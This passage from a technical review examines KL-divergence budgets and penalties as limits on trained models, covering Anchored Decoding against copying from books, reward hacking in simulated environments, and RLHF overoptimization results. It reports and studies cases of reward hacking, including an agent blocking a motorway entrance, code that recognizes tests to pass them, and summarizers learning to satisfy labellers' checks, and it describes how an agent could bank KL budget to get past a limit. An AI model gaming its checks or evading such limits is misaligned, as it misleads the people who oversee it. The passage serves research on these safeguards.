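For example, suppose only two words could come next. The strong model has memorized the passage and gives the original word a probability of 98%, while the safe model gives it 2%. With an allowance of 1 nat, the mixture gives the original word 43%. If five such choices occur in a row, each with a 1-nat allowance, the chance of copying all five words is about 1.4%.

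The allowance at token t, counting from 1, is

kₜ = max( 0, k·t − KL used so far − debt )

where k is the setting the user chooses. Subtracting only the KL used so far banks any unused allowance for later tokens. The debt is an initial deduction for risky prompts. To calculate it, the method finds how much likelier each token of the prompt is under the strong model than under the safe one, and averages the five largest log ratios, counting any negative ones as zero. The opening line of a famous novel produces a large debt because the strong model recognizes it. With a debt of 4 nats, the safe model would write the first 40 tokens alone at k = 0.1, but only the first two at k = 1.5.

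He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They combined six measures of copying, from long exact matches to looser overlap in wording, and calculated how much of the gap between the strong and safe models each method closed. They compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. They measured factuality as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency as a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

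| Safe model | Strong model | Safe model alone | Best earlier method | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
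| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.47 / 3.97 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | 0.56 / 4.46 |

(Each cell gives factuality and then fluency. For earlier methods, the two figures may come from different methods.)

Anchored Decoding was the best method on both measures for every pair. The largest gain over the safe model was in factuality. Comma 7B's fluency was already 4.1 without the strong model, so it had less room to improve. For the first pair, where both models split text into the same tokens, generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the strong model alone. The other five pairs required a version that works one byte at a time.

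The limit also suppresses some useful knowledge, because a fact that only the strong model has learned produces the same kind of divergence as a memorized sentence. As k increased, the accuracy of the biographies recovered quickly for well-known people but more slowly for obscure ones.

### What the ablations say about a lump sum

Using TinyComma and Llama 3.1, He and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the same total budget between tokens. One version gave every token a fixed cap and discarded any unused budget. Another made the whole budget available from the start, so the strong model wrote freely until the budget ran out and the safe model wrote the rest. Banking unused budget gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either version.

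The lump sum is the version closest to a plain episode budget. Its weakness is that it allows the most freedom near the start of the text, where He and colleagues found that most copied passages began. A fixed per-token cap limits early copying, but it can't carry unused allowance from easy tokens over to a later token where the strong model can add something useful.

Removing the initial debt made the trade-off worse, as did averaging over all the prompt's tokens instead of the five largest ratios. Limiting the largest probability ratio at each token, instead of the KL divergence, gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality.

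### Does the guarantee explain the protection?

He and colleagues tested values of k from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, which total 20 to 4,000 nats over 200 tokens. The byte-level version used the same values per byte over 800 bytes, for totals of 80 to 16,000 nats. Even the smallest of these totals is large compared with the budgets in the earlier tables, but a long exact copy is also extremely unlikely under the safe model.

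Suppose a protected passage is 50 tokens long and the safe model gives each of its tokens a probability of 5%. Forcing the whole passage takes about 150 nats. The formal guarantee caps the expected KL over the whole text, so the binary KL bound applies. But the method also caps the sum along every individual text, a much stricter limit. The table shows the highest probability of copying this passage that each limit allows, ignoring the debt.

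| k (nats per token) | Total for 200 tokens | Cap on the expected total | Cap on every text, passage anywhere | Cap on every text, passage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 14% | negligible | negligible |
| 0.5 | 100 nats | 67% | 0.005% | negligible |
| 1 | 200 nats | 100% | 100% | negligible |
| 2 | 400 nats | 100% | 100% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 600 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Negligible means less than one in a trillion.)

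The guarantee on the expected total is weak at all of these settings, because a model could use 150 nats to copy the passage in some texts, use nothing in the others, and still have a low average. The cap on every text rules this out. Copying 50 tokens takes 50 unlikely choices in a row, and a model that can only partly force each one will almost certainly miss at least one. The last column is lower still because the banking rule releases the budget gradually, leaving only 50k nats for the first 50 tokens.

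So the method's guarantee against exact copying is stronger than its main theorem suggests, at least for small k. But these figures depend on the assumed 5% and cover only one exact passage. Much of the copying that He and colleagues measured was looser overlap, which the safe model is far more likely to produce, so the limits on it are weaker.

The total can't explain the ablations either. Banking, a fixed cap and a lump sum have essentially the same total, but the protection they give differs. A better explanation is that the limit happens to take effect where copying occurs. When He and colleagues compared 180 prompts each from copyrighted novels, new stories and biographies, large divergences between the two models were most common for the novels. During a memorized passage, the strong model gives the next word a probability near 1 and the safe model doesn't, so the limit often changes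 the word. The strong model then continues from a different text and may not return to the original.

This protection depends on the strong model not trying to copy. At k = 3, He and colleagues found that the limit rarely took effect and the output distribution was almost the same as the strong model's. An agent rewarded for copying could save its budget on easy tokens and use it to get past the hard ones. At k = 1, it would have enough budget for the passage in the table by about the 150th token, if it had used none before the passage began.

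### Penalties in simulated environments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested agents that did search for high proxy reward. They compared penalties on divergence from a base policy in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the agent controls a few autonomous cars. The true reward is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the agent blocks a motorway entrance so that cars already on the motorway can go faster.
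- In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patients' health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.
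- In language-model training, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.

In each case, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty made the true reward much lower than the base policy's.

One of the penalties was the discounted sum of per-action KL. An episode KL budget limits the same sum without the discounting. Other penalties used the KL or chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated these divergences with a second network trained to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's.

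Their main theorem explains why they favour chi-squared on occupancies. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation r under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Here χ² is the average probability ratio minus one, twice the value under the convention used earlier. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing. In some environments, no policy can make the guaranteed gain positive.

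The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Per-action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
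| Per-action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as per-action |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as per-action |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

(The occupancy rows cover states and actions together.)

Per-action KL prevented severe reward hacking in every environment, but it often allowed little improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, any improvement was within the variation between runs. In the glucose simulation, switching to occupancies produced nearly all of the improvement over per-action KL, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In the tomato world, neither change did much alone, but together they had a large effect.

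In the glucose experiment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can have a small divergence per action, yet these deviations add up and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on per-action divergence strong enough to prevent this also discourages the many small dose changes that would help the patient. A penalty on occupancies can distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones because it responds to unusual glucose levels.

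Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on per-action divergence can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, but the theorem averages the divergence over the discounted episode. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a permanently bad one, and the agent doubles that chance. If the base chance is one in 1,000, doubling it adds only 0.0004 nats per step. But the agent stays in the good state for about 500 steps, so the total is about 0.19 nats for an episode that starts there. As episodes get longer and the chance of leaving shrinks in proportion, the average goes to zero while the total stays the same. The change would therefore still count toward a cap on the total, but the cap would have to be very small to prevent it.

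More generally, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the discounted total of per-action KL. A budget on that total therefore limits both. For a language model writing a text, the two are equal, because each partial text can arise in only one way. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, the two stay equal even when the user's replies are random. They can differ if the agent could reach the same state in many ways, as when the state is the current contents of a database.

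These results are probably better than a designer would get in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which designers normally can't see. Penalties on occupancies did work over a wider range of weights, but none of the penalties is a firm limit. In the traffic simulation, the variant that applied KL to states alone had a median of −1.34 thousand and a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

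### Comparing the designs

| | Mixtral teacher | Anchored Decoding | *Correlated Proxies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Worse teaching, mostly through silence | Copying from protected books | True reward below the base policy's |
| Limit | Enforced at each token from a total of 10 or 20 nats | Enforced at each token, with totals from 20 nats upwards | Penalty only, with its weight chosen afterwards |
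| Did training search for exploits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reference | A general text predictor | A model that had not trained on the protected books | A policy chosen to suit each environment |

Whether an agent is trained to exploit a KL limit matters more than the size of the limit. Anchored Decoding reduced copying with KL totals at least as large as those that failed to keep the Mixtral teacher talking. Its strong model wasn't rewarded for using KL to copy, whereas the teacher's training rewarded any use of KL that raised its score. Anchored Decoding's success therefore doesn't show that a similar limit would hold against an agent trained to get round it.

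The reference policies also differed in how well they ruled out the harm. Mixtral readily continued a run of empty turns once it had started, so the budget had to prevent the first few. A safe model that has never seen a particular novel doesn't get much better at predicting the text after a few correct words, so each further sentence uses up more of the KL budget. The same budget therefore protects better against harms that require many separate unlikely choices than against harms that require only one unlikely change in behavior at the start.

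The harms in all these experiments were common enough to measure directly. Silence filled whole transcripts, copying appeared in ordinary samples, and blocked traffic lowered the average reward. None of the experiments tested the theory's predictions for rare harms, such as those with a base risk of one in a million. A test could plant a rare, harmless marker behaviour in a reference model, reward an agent for producing it, and enforce KL budgets of different sizes. The results would show how close trained agents come to the theoretical limit.

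## Measurements from the training of language models

When a language model writes one response to a prompt, the response is the episode and each token is a step. Developers who limit KL here usually do it with a penalty rather than a budget. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the pattern. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model r to predict the choices, and then trained a version of GPT-2 to maximize the average of

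r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt and y is the response. By the chain rule, the average of this log ratio is the episode KL, and a program can subtract each token's share separately.

### Steering the total to a target

Runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target and adjusted λ during training:

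error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = old λ · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Each adjustment changes λ by at most 2%, so doubling λ takes at least 35 adjustments. The targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text. The continuations had only 24 tokens, so these targets are loose limits.

The controller approximates a budget because it searches for the λ at which the model's KL divergence matches the chosen target. But the target applies to an average over both prompts and responses, so a model could use 100 nats on one prompt in twenty and about 5 on the others, and still meet a target of 10.

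The controller also reacts only after the KL has changed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive controller in which the model moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward, and the reward then fell. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used an adaptive controller, and discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20. This cutoff was a rule of thumb, based on experience that higher values went with repetitive reward hacking.

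Ziegler and colleagues also checked how close training comes to the best reward possible at a given KL. They used a known reward (a classifier of positive reviews) and estimated the optimum by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million episodes the trained models fell well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The optimum is therefore a reasonable guide to what long training can reach, at least at the small KL divergences where reweighting works.

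### What the penalty really limits

Training code has to estimate the KL from sampled tokens, and two decisions about the estimate can change what the penalty does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. If ρ is the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the agent's, they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators give the right KL on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. Developers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, the function that the software differentiates to update the model.

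To lower the KL, training has to make responses with high log ratios less likely. Putting K1 in the reward does this. When K1 is in the loss, the software holds the sampled text fixed and computes how the estimate changes with the model's parameters. This change averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty therefore adds noise to training without moving the model towards the reference on average, even though the KL in the training log is correct.

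Using K3 in the loss does pull the model back toward the reference, but it does so by lowering KL(reference ‖ agent) at each token. GRPO, a widely used method that compares several responses to the same prompt, made using K3 in the loss popular. As explained earlier, limiting the KL in that direction does little to stop an agent from doing things the reference almost never does.

Putting K3 in the reward produces a gradient that lowers KL(agent ‖ reference) but raises KL(reference ‖ agent), so it encourages the agent to stop doing some things the reference does.

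| Estimator and placement | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Lowers KL(agent ‖ reference) | Stable, highest accuracy |
| K1 in loss | None | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in reward | Lowers KL(agent ‖ reference), raises the reverse | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | Lowers KL(reference ‖ agent) at each token | Stable, lower accuracy |

Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. At λ = 0.05, the smaller model scored 64.0% on a mathematics test and 64.7% on college biology with K1 in the reward, compared with 61.3% and 52.5% with K3 in the loss. They compared the placements at equal λ, so part of the gap may come from how strongly each one restrains the model. The more important result for safety is that a logged KL value shows how far a model has moved but not whether anything was restraining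 it.

### True reward against the square root of KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of what happens as KL grows, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

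They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The formulas imply that the gold score loses its whole gain by 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-N, and by 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

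Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Policy size had surprisingly little effect on the peak's location, which was at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a KL limit keeps the model from going far past the peak in gold score, but doesn't steer it towards better policies at the same distance. To choose the limit, developers would then need to know where the peak is, which depends on the true reward that they can't see.

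Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as in the earlier example of the steering robot. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. They add that a very small, targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

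Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels over k rounds would move the peak to k² times its original KL. They haven't tested this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up.

### How later work changed the picture

The reinforcement learning curve also fits data from at least one new setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but didn't prevent the decline in quality.

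Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a budget of K nats, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

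σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The first limit is the σ√(2B) from the discussion of damage without a maximum. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more KL can't improve the true reward. Each further nat of useful budget therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a useful budget of at most 13.3 nats.

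To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew very slowly as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. Because the first two fit almost equally well, the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

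The test prompts were all new, so the proxies must have generalized to responses that nobody had compared. The theoretical model rules out such generalization, so the good fit, though encouraging, doesn't confirm the explanation. The experiments also selected or reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and best-of-N reached only about 8 nats.

### Staying close without a penalty

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Models trained this way can stay fairly close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some versions learned by imitating given answers, and others by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When performance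 on the new task was equal, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

The KL divergence measured on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. These figures are for KL(reference ‖ agent). A budget limits KL(agent ‖ reference), which explained 93% in the image task.

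Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current answers. If the reward is only right or wrong, keeping only the model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original, with KL taken in the same direction as in the budget. They prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent.

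For a problem that the original model solves 10% of the time, the closest distribution that always solves it has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the original model. This distribution is also a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so it makes no answer more than ten times as likely. Training a network doesn't guarantee this limit, because the network only approximates the distribution and may keep changing after it reaches a perfect score.

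Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation in one experiment on the image task. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions and trained a network to imitate those. It forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that they don't know why a larger KL on a new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. They also measured forgetting as a lower score on ordinary benchmarks, which is very different from a rare harm.

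### Few tokens change, but the total can be large

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) examined where in a response the changes from training occur. They compared the token probabilities of the original Qwen2.5-32B with those of trained versions, at every token of texts the trained versions had written. One version was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which constrains the model more. The team then swapped tokens between the original and trained models, only where their probabilities differed most, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems.

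| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | over 98% | over 83% |
| Accuracy before and after training | 8% and 26% | 8% and 45% |
| Changed tokens per response that gave the original model about the same accuracy | 38 (3.9%) | 280 (7.8%) |
| Changed tokens per response that removed the trained model's gain | 29 (5%) | 173 (10.1%) |

This is roughly what the theory of an optimal agent predicts, since such an agent diverges from the reference where the choice of action matters most and otherwise copies it. Most of the individual changes were also unsurprising. At the positions with large differences, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time.

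A small average KL per token can still add up to a large total. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats, so their figures don't give the episode KL directly. But KL(agent ‖ reference) is always at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a token above 0.1, which the team counts as a high divergence, adds at least 0.2 nats. A response with 280 such tokens would total at least 56 nats, which averages only 0.016 nats per token over the roughly 3,600 tokens that the table implies for a DAPO response.

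A total of 56 nats is far above every budget in the earlier harm tables, and about twice what is needed to force an outcome with a base risk of one in a trillion. Training on mathematics gives the model no incentive to cause such an outcome, but a KL budget of that size would not prevent it. A strict cap on the KL at each token would stop the large changes, but it would also remove much of the gain in accuracy.

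### Which recipes still use a penalty

The KL penalty towards a fixed reference has become less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on language-model training, describes the change. A small fixed λ, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct, replaced adaptive controllers, and many recipes for reasoning models then dropped the penalty. Among recent models, GLM-5 was trained without the penalty, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained with neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

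Developers usually remove the KL penalty because it slows learning. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. In a direct test for TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, but less convincing for a coding agent that can pass a set of tests without solving the underlying problem.

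Developers' concerns have also changed now that agents take many steps. In TMax, training was stable when episodes had fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. The main problem was the growing gap between the model that generates the episodes and the one that training updates, so newer methods limit that gap instead. Like other trust regions, this doesn't limit how far the model ends up from where it started.

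A penalty can still stabilize training when the episodes come from an older copy of the model. In tests by Shah and colleagues, such training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, with λ at only 0.005. They add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty, although each reset would also restart a safety budget.

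A KL penalty also doesn't reliably prevent late failures. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute this to the model settling on a single strategy, and prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent that when the best strategy's reward is far enough above the next best. A KL budget would do little better, because a model that starts with four equally likely strategies needs a divergence of only log 4, or about 1.4 nats, to use one of them every time.

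### Does closeness explain mild behaviour?

Game-playing agents of the 2010s were known for bizarre strategies that nobody had intended, and language models can seem less prone to them. One explanation is that language models start by imitating people, and later training shifts probability among things they already do. A plan that no person would consider rarely comes up, so this training rarely reinforces it.

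Some of the evidence suggests that the KL penalty keeps trained models close to the reference policy. Without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues got strings of repeated words instead of cheerful prose. But the results on forgetting and sparse changes suggest that on-policy training keeps models fairly close even without a penalty, so the penalty can't fully explain why they stay close.

The reply is that staying close to a language model mostly preserves how text reads, and that fluent, sensible paragraphs can still lead up to blatant reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues produced an extreme case when a coding error reversed the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "maximally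 bad output" rather than gibberish.

Their summarization models failed less obviously. Under a KL penalty, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were checking for copying because it was quick, in which case the models had learned to satisfy that check.

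Keeping a policy close to the original model prevents less cheating when the task is harder. Suppose a model can pass a set of software tests either by solving the problem or by cheating with code that recognizes the tests, and that it cheats once in 1,000 attempts. The cheating code may look ordinary. On an easy problem that the model solves honestly half of the time, the closest policy that always passes has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original and cheats in 0.2% of attempts. On a hard problem that the model solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, the closest such policy has a divergence of 6.8 nats and cheats in 91% of attempts.

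Correlations between KL and behaviour can't establish that KL causes changes in behaviour. During a single run, the KL, the proxy reward and the number of updates all tend to rise together, so any of them could appear to be the cause. Gao and colleagues obtained better evidence by varying the KL penalty, but they also found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning behave differently at the same KL, so behaviour must depend on more than the amount of KL.

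These studies also measure how models used their KL under one particular reward. Seeing one model use 10 nats to get better at mathematics is little help in predicting what another model would do with 10 nats if its reward favoured a harmful action.

Tests on random prompts can also miss the rare prompts on which a model diverges most. If a model diverges from the reference by 100 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and matches it on all the others, a developer who tests it on 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no divergence.
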